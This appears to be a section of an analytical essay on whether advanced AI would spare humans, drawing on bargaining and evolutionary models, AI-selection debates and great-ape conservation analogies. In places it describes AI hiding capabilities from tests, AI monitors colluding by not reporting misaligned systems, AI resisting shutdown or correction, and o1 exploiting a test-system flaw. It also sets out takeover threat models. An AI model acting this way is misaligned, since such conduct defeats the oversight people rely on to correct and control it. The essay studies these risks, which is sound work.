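Since people need more than 0.2, a deal that benefits both sides is possible only while independence is below 0.8. An AI with a capability of 10 produces 8 if it leaves people a share of 0.2. With an independence of 0.5 it would produce only 5 alone, so it gains from the partnership. With an independence of 0.9 it would produce 9 alone, so it loses. Raising capability to 100 multiplies these outputs by ten and changes neither result. In this part of the model, whether an AI can be a safe partner depends on how much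 it needs people, not on how capable it is.

The model also includes a minimum share that keeps human workers and institutions functioning. If that minimum is above 0.2, it sets the limit instead.

### A possible deal and the actual deal

Even if a deal that benefits both sides is possible, they may not reach it. People's bargaining power depends on how they would fare if talks failed, and by then the AI may have taken land or energy they had before. Suppose failed talks would leave them with half their earlier welfare, or 0.316. An AI with all the bargaining power could then offer them a share of about 0.076. They would accept, since refusing would get them no more, but they would be only half as well off as before AI. Because the deal is peaceful and both sides agree to it, it might look like cooperation from outside.

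Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but when the AI did not care at all about the other side, the two sides reached one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities, but they show how much bargaining power matters in the model.

Who has something to sell also matters. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if talks failed, however much the AI needs the product. In one example, an elite 5% of the population controls the computing supply chain and stays better off than before AI, even if the AI doesn't care about them, until the AI's independence passes 0.92. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI must already care about them a good deal when its independence is only 0.5. Most beehives are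 in the same position as everyone else, since a farmer who needs bees can rent them from another beekeeper.

### Threats

People may also have leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. Let γ be the damage as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. The AI will leave people better off than before only if:

0.2 < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose independence is 0.9 and people could destroy 1.5 units of output. For an AI with a capability of 10, γ is 0.15. Need and fear together come to 0.25, which is enough. If capability grows to 100 and people can still destroy only 1.5 units, γ falls to 0.015 and the total to 0.115, which is too little. To keep γ from falling, the output people could destroy would have to grow as fast as the AI's capability.

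Once the AI is fully independent, people's only protection is the threat they pose to it. A large enough threat can still protect them, but Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no people. Like the nuclear powers in Bengio and colleagues' comparison, the AI would have a reason to look for ways to disarm the other side.

### How much the AI would have to care

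An AI might also leave people resources because it cares about their welfare. Mohseni measures this by α, the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI gives to human welfare, with the remaining 1 − α going to its own goal.

For a fully independent AI, leaving people a share of 0.2 costs 0.2κ in output and gives them a welfare of 0.632. The AI prefers this to taking everything only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α) × 0.2κ, so α must be at least:

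0.2κ/(0.2κ + 0.632)

| Capability | Output the AI gives up | Least care required | Care required if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The more the AI could do with the resources, the more it must care about people to leave those resources alone. The exact figures mean little, since they depend on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's output, but the level of care required would still rise towards 1 in any fixed units. This counts against the hope that slight concern for people would be enough, at least if the AI always has a use for more resources.

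### Selection among AI variants

Even an AI that cares enough may not stay that way if developers copy and modify it. Mohseni supposes that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that leaves people 0.2 of the resources keeps 0.8, while a misaligned variant that leaves them nothing keeps 1 and so would spread faster. The restrained predators lost out to greedy ones for the same reason.

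Sanctions can make up for it. Suppose monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

σq < 0.2

If a variant loses half its resources when caught, monitors must catch at least 40% of such variants. Sanctions also include developers withdrawing a bad model and customers abandoning it. This makes the process more like breeding farm animals than like natural selection, with people as the breeders.

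The protection may weaken just when people need it. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an AI that cares about them may gain by hiding its abilities. Tests would then reveal less as AI improved. Using AI systems as monitors adds another danger, because misaligned monitors may not report other misaligned systems. If monitors catch 60% of misaligned variants when all the monitors are reliable, misaligned variants die out when they make up less than a third of all variants and take over when they make up more.

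A single AI that cares about people can't make up for others that don't. If several AIs care, each would prefer that another one spend the resources to help. The AIs that spend least on helping then grow fastest, much as the AI lineages in Lo and Zhao's model gain when their rivals spend resources on people.

### The assumptions behind the result

Mohseni derives mathematically what follows if people lose their leverage, but he assumes that they will lose it. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent of people and gains bargaining power, while people can do less damage relative to what it produces and suffer more harm if talks fail. But new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, and AI might then never become independent.

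The first assumption seems likely to hold in the long run, because companies are trying to make it true. Robots that could build and repair everything AI runs on would largely achieve that. But nobody can use the model, or AI's capability alone, to predict when this will happen. Mohseni therefore recommends measuring how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is.

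He also recommends making binding agreements early. An AI about to become much stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. People who expect those terms to get worse may prefer to halt its development, even if both sides could gain from continuing. Enforcement makes a promise more credible, and people are best able to insist on it while the AI still needs them.

### If the AI has enough

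The required care rises with capability only if the AI has insatiable goals, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. In the worked example, if the AI's output kept the value it has at a capability of 1, the required care would be only 0.24, however capable the AI became. An AI that already had everything it wanted would lose nothing by leaving people their share, so the slightest concern for them would be enough.

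Growth could also reduce the share needed to support people. If AI raised human productivity from 5 to 50 while its own capability rose from 10 to 100, people would need only 0.02, and the required care would stay at 0.76. Mohseni accepts this reasoning but doubts that human needs can shrink forever, since people will always need some land, food and energy. An AI that doesn't care about people at all also has no reason to leave them even 0.02, unless it needs them or has all it wants.

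He adds that people may want more than comfort. If they value being able to correct the AI, they need one that accepts correction. Even an AI with modest goals might resist correction that could stop it from reaching those goals.

### If the law protects people

Institutions might give an AI a reason to keep people alive when its own interests otherwise wouldn't. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that AI systems should have the right to make contracts and own property. People and AI could then trade repeatedly, and an AI that started a conflict would lose its future gains from that trade.

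Suppose that trading with people brings an AI 10 a year, starting next year, and seizing their property would bring it 60 once. At a discount rate of 10%, future trade is worth 100 today, so the AI does better to keep trading. If it becomes less dependent on people and trade brings only 5 a year, future trade is worth only 50 and seizing the property is better. Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit and set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Their proposal could still be valuable for the less capable AIs that come first.

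The economist Robin Hanson has argued that shared law matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from what they own. This arrangement would be more durable if AIs needed the same law to deal with one another. An AI that robbed people might then lose the trust of other AIs, and losing that trust could hurt it more as the AI economy grew. That would answer Mohseni's point that human threats shrink in comparison with what AI can produce. But AIs could also apply the law only among themselves, as slave-owning societies protected property while denying rights to the enslaved.

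Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law. If other AIs do it, people's safety depends on whether those AIs care about them. Building the law into the AI as a limit it cannot break is already a form of alignment. The computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that AI will remain subservient because people set its goals also relies on a form of alignment. If he is right, the people who control the AI are the stronger party, and everyone else depends on how much those people care about them.

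### If the AI leaves people alone

An AI that needs nothing from people may also have less reason to harm them, as the AI writer Matthew Barnett argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). Needing someone can be a reason to control them. Beekeepers confine and breed bees because they want honey and pollination, and farmers worked horses because they had no tractors. An AI that made its own chips would not need to force people to make them.

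Mohseni agrees that people could keep all they had before AI, even after the partnership ended, if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from them. He thinks they would lose out if the AI wanted the same land, energy or materials, even if it only outbid them and never attacked. Barnett's point is therefore strongest for an AI with limited goals, or one that can meet its needs where nobody lives.

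## A model of AI systems that depend on human repair

The models of bargaining and theft assume an AI that works out what it would lose without people. In Lo and Zhao's model of November 2026, a behavior becomes more common if the AI systems that show it multiply faster, whether or not they recognize that they need people. Lo and Zhao calculate when dependence on people would make helpfulness spread this way, and find that it can, but only under narrow conditions.

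### Families that fail together

Each individual in the model is an AI instance, defined as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that share a design and an inherited way of behaving form a lineage, such as one developer's family of models. A lineage multiplies through deployment, because the money and attention its instances earn support more instances in the next cycle of training and release. Lo and Zhao put a cycle at three months to a year, so 25 to 120 cycles fit into one human generation.

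In an ordinary cycle, a self-directed instance puts all its earnings into multiplying. A helpful instance spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work. If c is 0.10, helpful instances leave 90 successors for every 100 left by the same number of self-directed instances.

Every lineage benefits from healthier, more numerous people, so both kinds grow faster by the same factor, and the helpful kind still falls behind by 10% a cycle. If the two kinds start out in equal numbers, after 20 cycles there are 12 helpful instances for every 100 self-directed ones, however much good the helpful ones have done.

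Shared failures can reverse this. The instances of a lineage run on the same software, hardware and power supplies, so one fault can stop them all. Such a shock occurs in each cycle with probability p, and afterwards an instance leaves successors only if something restores it. The lineage's own repair gives every instance h_A successors on average. People's repair gives h_H more to each instance they restore. They restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they pick out the helpful ones. At s = 1/2 they restore both kinds equally often, so helping still brings no advantage. Above that, helpful instances leave slightly fewer successors than self-directed ones in an ordinary cycle, but more on average after a shock.

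Insurance matters a great deal because growth multiplies, so a lineage that falls to zero once stays at zero, however fast it grew before. The table follows five lineages through 49 ordinary cycles and one shock, with c = 0.10. In this example, people never make mistakes, each instance they restore leaves one successor, and AI has no repair of its own. Sizes are percentages of the never-helping lineage's size just before the shock.

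| Share of instances that help | Size before the shock | Size after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 5% | 78 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 37 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| All | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The lineage in which a fifth of the instances help ends up largest. The one in which they all help survives the shock intact, but by then helping has used up so many of its resources that the lineage is very small.

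### The share that selection favours

If people help only with repair, the share of helpful instances that selection favours is:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the cost of helping. The next term is the value lost because people sometimes restore instances that never helped, and the last is the value lost because the lineage can repair itself.

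With one shock in 50 cycles (p = 0.02) and a cost of c = 0.10, p/c is 0.2. The other terms can only lower this value, so at most 20% of instances help. If people are right 95% of the time, the share falls to about 15%. If AI can also do a tenth as much repair as people can, the share falls below 4%.

The share of helpful instances is zero if people identify them correctly less than about 86% of the time, even when AI cannot repair itself at all. It is also zero once AI's capacity for self-repair exceeds about a fifth of human repair capacity, even when people never make a mistake. A lineage could still gain a lot from human repair at that point, but less than it would lose by being helpful enough to earn it. AI can therefore go on needing people long after that need has stopped making it helpful.

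The formula also assumes that instances act independently. If every copy of a model does the same thing in a given cycle, a lineage can't hedge by having only some copies help, and Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours helping either always or never. In the example, their equations imply that selection favours helping only if people are right more than 99.4% of the time. Even with perfect accuracy, it stops favouring help once self-repair reaches 0.6% of human capacity. Copies of one model have a lot in common, so these stricter figures may be more realistic.

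People can also reward helpful systems in ordinary times, with money, data or chips. If the reward is a fraction B of an instance's ordinary earnings, selection favours helping all the time when:

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

At 95% accuracy and a cost of 0.10, a reward of about 11% is enough, with or without shocks. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness. Reward is a more promising route than repair and closer to how the AI business works. Customers pay for AI every day, but Lo and Zhao have no record of failures that destroyed every copy that nobody restored, so they cannot estimate how often one would happen.

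### Why some help may not be enough

Selection favours whatever share makes the lineage grow fastest, which may be too small to keep people alive. In the model, the human population has its own growth rate. Helpful instances raise it, self-directed ones lower it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If AI can outgrow people without their repair, and there is no limit to how strong its influence can become, people survive in the long run only if the helpful share is larger than:

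β₋/(β₊ + β₋)

Here β₊ is the good that a helpful instance does and β₋ is the harm that a self-directed one does. In the worked example the helpful share never exceeds 20%, so a helpful instance would have to do more than four times as much good as a self-directed one does harm, and nearly six times as much at a share of 15%. If AI's influence levels off, people's own growth can make up for part of the harm, so a smaller helpful share is enough.

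Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values, with no self-repair and no ordinary rewards. The favoured share was large enough for people in only 2.4% of them. Allowing self-repair at a tenth of human capacity left no helpfulness in 95% of the combinations, while an ordinary reward of 20% raised the 2.4% to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the ranges that Lo and Zhao chose, so the 2.4% is not an estimate of humanity's chances. When they made all four main ranges more favourable, the share was large enough in 99.7% of cases.

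### How helpfulness wears away

Helpfulness can disappear just because AI becomes more common. Suppose each instance takes time and effort to repair, so a growing number of instances must share the same human repair crews. At first, self-repair is 2% of human capacity and people never make a mistake, so 18% of instances help. If the number of instances then grows tenfold, each can expect a tenth as much human repair. Self-repair is now 20% of the human repair each instance can expect, and the helpful share falls to 0.4%, although AI has become no better at repairing itself. Lo and Zhao prove that if AI can keep growing without people, helpfulness eventually disappears for good. Some repairs avoid this problem, since one software patch can serve any number of copies.

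A lineage can also spend its earnings on its own repair. If people are right 95% of the time, each unit of earnings spent on helping brings 9 units of human repair after a shock. Selection favours helping until a unit spent on self-repair brings more than 9 units of repair. Beyond that point, selection favours self-repair alone and the helpful share drops straight to zero, so an observer who watched only how much AI helped people would get no warning.

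The model also depends on people checking which systems have helped. Checking takes effort, and people who don't check benefit too. In the example, if those who check never make a mistake and the rest restore instances at random, more than 71% of people have to check before any helpfulness spreads. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited habit. If everyone shares the benefits equally, people who check have fewer descendants than people who don't, and the habit dies out. If those who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves, the habit can last, but only if enough people already have it.

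This is the least convincing part of the model. People can tax everyone to pay a few inspectors. Milk, for example, is safe to drink even though hardly any shoppers test it. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change the result. The remaining worry is political, since governments would have to keep paying the inspectors and protecting their independence.

### If AI cannot repair itself

In the model, AI with no self-repair cannot drive the human population to zero, even if it does people more harm than good. As the human population falls, people can do less repair, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. The smaller AI population does less harm, and people recover. In one simulation, only 20% of AI instances helped people, less than the 32% that people needed. AI spread, people declined, AI collapsed for lack of repair, and people recovered until AI began to spread again.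 The prey of a specialist predator has the same protection in the Lotka-Volterra equations.

AI's dependence on human repair is weak protection for the same reasons. The model lets a population fall to a fraction of a person and then recover, like the fraction of a fox that started a second epidemic. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers never settle towards zero, but the numbers could still fall so low that real people would have died out. The feedback also works only when a shock comes. If there is one shock in 50 cycles on average and a cycle lasts a year, AI would go an average of 50 years without needing repair, and by then there might be nobody left to do it.

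When AI can repair itself well enough to grow without people, the result can depend on luck. A larger human population can do more repair, which favours helpful AI, which lets the population grow further. Decline reinforces itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, and within ten human generations helpfulness had reached the level people needed in 52% of them. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back while human numbers rose, and people went on to flourish. In another run with only one shock, AI spread too fast and people declined towards zero.

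### Chips, power and repair in 2026

These results depend heavily on how much of its own repair work AI can do. In 2026 people still do the physical work that Gregory Stock describes, from mining to building chip factories. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, from April 2026, lists energy, maintenance, data and legal permission among the things AI gets from people. Lo and Zhao write that people do much of the repair after a failure and still have considerable influence over which systems developers release, fund and copy.

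None of them measures this dependence. Lo and Zhao say that self-repair is hard to estimate, so nobody can tell how close AI is to the point where helping humans no longer benefits it. In the example, that point comes when self-repair reaches about a fifth of human capacity.

A single figure would hide differences between kinds of repair. One repair that Lo and Zhao mention is a software patch, which an AI that writes code might supply itself. Replacing a failed electrical transformer or rebuilding a chip factory requires physical work. AI might therefore be able to recover from a software fault but not from a long power failure. Physical repair might keep people useful after AI had taken over their other work, much as a shrunken mitochondrion is kept for its one remaining function, but only until robots could do the repairs.

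### A model with governance instead of selection

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* also models a relationship between people and AI that mutual benefit and good governance sustain. Its simulations track human well-being, AI development, the strength of governance and the level of conflict. In the model, conflict harms both people and AI, and governance restrains it.

With moderate governance, the simulated society reached 0.991 on an index that is high when people, AI and governance all do well and conflict is low. Without governance, AI dominated and the index was 0.320. Very strict governance prevented domination but held back AI so much that the index was only 0.352. In simulations from a grid of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination, and 7% to a state in which the partnership brought little benefit. The outcome depended mainly on how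 developed AI was at the start. Mutual benefit wasn't always good for people, because AI began to dominate when it gained too much from the partnership.

Lo and Zhao reach gloomier conclusions partly because helpful AI in their model has to compete with AI that doesn't help. The April model has no such rivals, so it cannot show whether an AI that took more and gave less would replace one that cooperated. Its general equations also move society at every moment in the direction that most improves an overall score, which rises with safety, mutual usefulness, reversibility and AI development and falls with conflict. That comes close to assuming that people and AI will look after their relationship. The model also keeps AI's need for people constant as AI develops, although most of the disagreement over Butler's conjecture is about what happens when that need shrinks.

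### Does natural selection describe AI?

Lo and Zhao's results matter for real AI only if something like natural selection shapes it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it does. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI meets all three because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that sell. These conditions don't require DNA, and web browsers evolved in a similar way, with Chrome spreading and Internet Explorer dying out.

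Hendrycks expects competition between companies to produce selfish AI, meaning AI that spreads at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. People choose which systems to use, but Hendrycks argues that competition leaves them little choice, because a company that picks a safer but less profitable system loses business to one that doesn't. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

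Hendrycks also considers deliberately making AI depend on people, for instance by designing it to work properly only if people are well. Very unequal partnerships do exist in nature. The algae inside a coral, for example, can give it as much as 90% of the organic material they make. But he thinks designed dependence would help only for a while, because AI could do most things more efficiently without people, and selection would favour any version that had lost the dependence. Selection also works against restrained predators and against the AI variants in Mohseni's model that leave people a share.

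The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* (2024) that AI meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but deny that this makes it selfish. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made most dogs gentle by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. Whether selection produces selfishness depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because developers decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself with small changes. Developers can also redesign a system from scratch or borrow ideas from a competitor's, which makes AI's family tree far more tangled than that of most animals.

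A technology can become safer under competition. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers care about crashes and regulators punish carelessness. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its own makers understand it poorly. They also admit that a domesticated animal or AI can still be dangerous, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal AI.

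For the AI industry as it stands, domestication seems the better description, because the selection that Lo and Zhao model can be very slow. In one set of simulations, the AI population took 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come close to the favoured share. Developers would replace the whole technology many times in that period. But Hendrycks is right that breeders under pressure don't always get what they want. Lo and Zhao's condition for rewards helps to show where domestication should work. Passengers notice a crash and stop buying tickets, so people identify safe airlines accurately and those airlines earn a large reward. Somebody who loses farmland or affordable power to a data centre may not be a customer of the AI company, and so may have no purchase to withhold. Market competition may therefore produce AI that treats its customers well but disregards the interests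 of other people.

Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if people lost control of how AI reproduces. Boudry and Friederich compare such a loss of control to an animal going feral. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment determines this. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network that announced the paper, the three researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". In his reply, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry takes them to agree that evolution alone does not make AI dangerous.

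Lo and Zhao's model illustrates what would happen after such a loss of control. Suppose that helping reduces an instance's earnings by 5%, and that people neither reward it nor favour helpful systems when making repairs. If at first half the instances always help and the other half never do, after 50 cycles, or about one human generation, there are about 8 helpful instances for every 100 of the others. Selection would soon remove good behaviour that developers had bred into AI unless people kept rewarding it.

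Boudry and Friederich doubt that an AI far more intelligent than people would leave its own development to chance, and expect it to design its successors to its own plans. Lo and Zhao's thresholds would not apply to an AI that did this, because it could keep or drop helpfulness regardless of what selection favoured. People's survival would then depend on what the AI wanted its successors to do.

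## Great apes and survival without being useful

Gorillas and chimpanzees live alongside humans, who are far more capable and don't need them. If these apes all disappeared, most people would lose neither food nor income. People could have exterminated them long ago but haven't. Some writers on AI find this reassuring, and others find it alarming.

### Two kinds of eastern gorilla

Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports opposite trends in the two subspecies of eastern gorilla. Mountain gorillas, which live in two forests in the highlands of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have increased from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to more than 1,000. Grauer's gorillas, which live only in the east of the Congo, have declined by about 60% in 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. Both subspecies are still far from full recovery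 across their historical ranges, with scores of 25% for mountain gorillas and 15% for Grauer's gorillas.

Mountain gorillas are probably still increasing in number. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) reports growth in the preliminary results of a new census. The last full counts, from 2015 and 2018, totaled 1,063 gorillas.

This recovery took an enormous effort. Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011), in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*, compared two sets of gorillas in the same mountains between 1967 and 2008. Rangers patrolled the whole area, but the groups that were used to people also had daily guards and vets who treated life-threatening wounds and illnesses. The guarded groups grew by 4.1% a year, while the others shrank by 0.7%. At those rates, 100 guarded gorillas would become about 334 in 30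 years, and 100 of the others would fall to 81. Veterinary care could explain up to 40% of the difference, and Robbins and colleagues attributed most of the rest to better protection from poachers. By then the mountains had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average, and they removed more than 1,500 snares a year.

Grauer's gorillas had much less protection during a war that began in 1996. Before the war, biologists estimated that there were 16,900 of them. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues, 2016) estimated that 3,800 survived. After a much larger survey, Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues raised that estimate to 6,800 in 2021, so the decline was severe but smaller than biologists had feared.

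The war brought militias and miners into remote forests, where they hunted for food. Gorillas provide a lot of meat, and because they move in groups on the ground, they are easier to track and shoot than chimpanzees. In the area the 2021 survey covered, gorilla numbers had fallen significantly since the 1990s but chimpanzee numbers had not. According to IUCN's *Four out of six great apes one step away from extinction*, hunting was the greatest threat to Grauer's gorillas even though killing great apes was illegal.

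Protection worked where people could keep it up. In the highland part of Kahuzi-Biega National Park, half the gorillas disappeared in the 1990s, when fighting disrupted anti-poaching patrols. The population recovered after 2000, once the park had restored protection and tourism. Over two decades, the violence in eastern Congo killed more than 150 park rangers.

### Why people have not killed them all

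Some apes survive because they live in places with little that people want. Plumptre and colleagues found Grauer's gorillas mainly in high, thickly forested areas far from where people were clearing trees, "effectively places people tend not to be". Remoteness protects apes only until somebody finds a use for the place, as miners did in the Congo. It does little to protect mountain gorillas. Up to 820 people per square kilometre live around their forests in the Virunga mountains, and farmers would presumably have cleared much of the land if governments had let them.

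Apes also survive because nobody gains anything by wiping them out. People killed 26 of the guarded gorillas that Robbins and colleagues studied. Militias shot 15, three died in snares set for other animals, and villagers or poachers killed the other eight for reasons that included meat, the pet trade and protecting crops. None of these people needed the species to disappear, but they also had little reason to stop killing gorillas as the species became rarer. The lack of a motive for extermination therefore did not protect individual gorillas.

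Some people care about apes enough to pay for their protection. Mountain gorillas bring in money, so they aren't a pure case of survival without usefulness. Nearly 20,000 tourists visited them in Rwanda in 2008, which earned the park service about $8 million. Xinhua reports that communities near Uganda's gorillas receive a share of the tourist income. But the gorillas are profitable only because visitors like seeing them alive. Conservation groups also pay for field staff, and their money mattered most when there was fighting.

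As people have become more powerful, their care for great apes has protected the animals better than remoteness has. Roads, guns and mines have made remote forests less safe, but the number of mountain gorillas has risen since the 1980s, even as human technology has advanced enormously. This is good evidence that a strong party can keep sparing a weak one it doesn't need while the gap between them widens.

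The Grauer's gorillas show that those who want to protect a weaker species also need enough control to do it. Many people wanted to save the gorillas, but armed groups controlled much of the forest. If there were several superintelligences, humans would likewise need the ones that cared about them to be able to restrain the others.

### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees and some other species "survive only because we deign to allow it". He uses the term "gorilla problem" for the prospect of people ending up in the same position. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, quoted by NZ Herald, he says that the apes have "essentially no future" beyond the one people permit.

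Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that people's greater intelligence gives them power over other species, and that they are now trying to build machines more intelligent than themselves. If they succeed, he says, they will have to find a way of "retaining power, forever" over something more powerful than they are. He proposes building AI that is uncertain what people want and therefore defers to them.

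The gorilla problem is about control as well as survival. A mountain gorilla with a guard and a vet is much safer than a Grauer's gorilla near a mining camp, but people decide what happens to both.

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* bases an objection on comparing AI with domesticated animals. Natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, but an AI designed by people might be highly intelligent and have no wish to dominate anyone. It might want nothing and just sit there.

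Russell answers in a 2019 article that even without an instinct for power or self-preservation, an AI would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then achieve whatever goal people had given it. The history of Grauer's gorillas supports him on a related point, because the miners who shot them had no particular wish to dominate them. They had come for minerals and needed to eat. An AI with no urge to dominate could similarly harm people if it wanted something from the places where they live.

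But Human Progress is right that people have an advantage gorillas never had. Gorillas had no influence over what humans came to value, whereas people choose how to train AI systems and which ones to release. That gives people a chance to build an AI that cares about them, if they can work out how.

### Musk's chimpanzees

Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, uses apes to argue the opposite. In a television interview with Tucker Carlson in April 2023, he said that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. He pointed out that people could hunt down and kill all chimpanzees, but are glad they exist and try to protect their habitats.

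Musk and Russell agree that apes are alive because people let them live, but they disagree about how reassuring that is. Musk is right that people have never tried to exterminate chimpanzees and that many work hard to protect them.

Chimpanzees have still done very badly. According to *Human-Borne Pathogens*, their number has fallen from about a million at the start of the twentieth century to between 172,000 and 300,000 in the wild today. They have died out in Benin, Burkina Faso, Gambia and Togo, four of the 25 countries where they used to live. A proportional loss would leave between 1.4 and 2.4 billion of today's roughly eight billion people. So if Musk's example is taken as a forecast, humanity would survive but suffer a catastrophe.

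Curiosity is also a weak reason to keep large numbers of anything. An AI that found people interesting might learn all it wanted from a few thousand of them, or prefer to run experiments on them. Musk's argument works only if the AI is glad that people exist and wants them to live well, which is much more than wanting to understand the universe.

### One part in two billion

Some AI researchers think that an AI caring even slightly about people could be enough to save them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, argued for this in online discussions with Nate Soares in 2023, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has made similar arguments. A superintelligence might eventually control resources far beyond the Earth. Sparing humanity would then take such a tiny share of those resources that the AI might do so even if it cared almost entirely about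 other things. Neither researcher thinks this makes people safe, since an AI might still kill a great many while taking over.

The cost is easy to estimate for an AI that uses all the Sun's light. It could collect the light with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar panels surrounding the Sun. To spare the Earth, it would have to leave a gap for the light that now reaches the planet. With R for the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d for its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, the share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth is:

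πR²/(4πd²) = R²/(4d²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, or about one part in two billion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, uses this number to argue against people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it. Yudkowsky says that Arnault would spend the money "if he wanted to", and that the argument depends almost entirely on that condition. Random generosity wouldn't help much either. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are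 far more possible things than that.

An AI that doesn't care about people at all gains by taking their sunlight, even if the gain is small. Christiano and Greenblatt can accept this, because their argument is about an AI that cares slightly. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily spare the resources. The two sides disagree about how likely an AI is to care even slightly.

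### When slight care is enough

The outcome also depends on how the AI weighs people against its other goals. The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much light as reaches the Earth. If an AI captured all of that light and set aside a billionth of it for people, the amount set aside would be about 2.2 times what reaches the Earth, which is more than enough to leave the Earth its share.

Suppose a different AI values humanity's survival as much as half a unit of sunlight, and an extra unit is always worth the same to it, however many it already has. It will take the Earth's light, because it gains a whole unit and loses something worth half a unit. It would make the same choice whether it had ten other units or two billion, which is why the care required in Mohseni's model rose with capability instead of falling.

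An AI that cares slightly about a weaker agent is most likely to keep it alive if the AI divides its resources among several goals, or if extra energy matters less to the AI the more it has, just as $77 matters less to a billionaire than to a poor person.

Yudkowsky doubts that AI will stay so easygoing. If one escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would count this as a failure and build another. He also points to a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy output the answer. He thinks training AI to solve harder problems also trains it to be this persistent. An AI with modest goals might also build an ambitious one to do its work.

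This is a reasonable expectation about AI in general, because companies make money from persistent systems. But it does not prove that an AI must want all the available sunlight, because an AI can be persistent in finishing a task without having a task that never ends.

The figure of one part in two billion also applies only once the AI has finished expanding. An AI still confined to the Earth would have no distant resources to make up for what it left to people. If it ran on solar panels, it would lose up to half its energy by leaving people half the land. If it waited until it could move into space, it would lose time. Sparing people would therefore set the AI back most early on, when they were also most able to get in its way.

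### Being alive and having a future

Keeping people alive could take far fewer resources than leaving them the Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes more energy than this, but an AI that wanted only to keep people alive with as few resources as possible could still take most of the planet.

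Survival can therefore mean very different things, as it does for gorillas:

| | Mountain gorillas | Grauer's gorillas |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Still exist | Still exist |
| Numbers | Over 1,000, up from under 620 in the 1980s | Under 7,000, down about 60% in 20 years |
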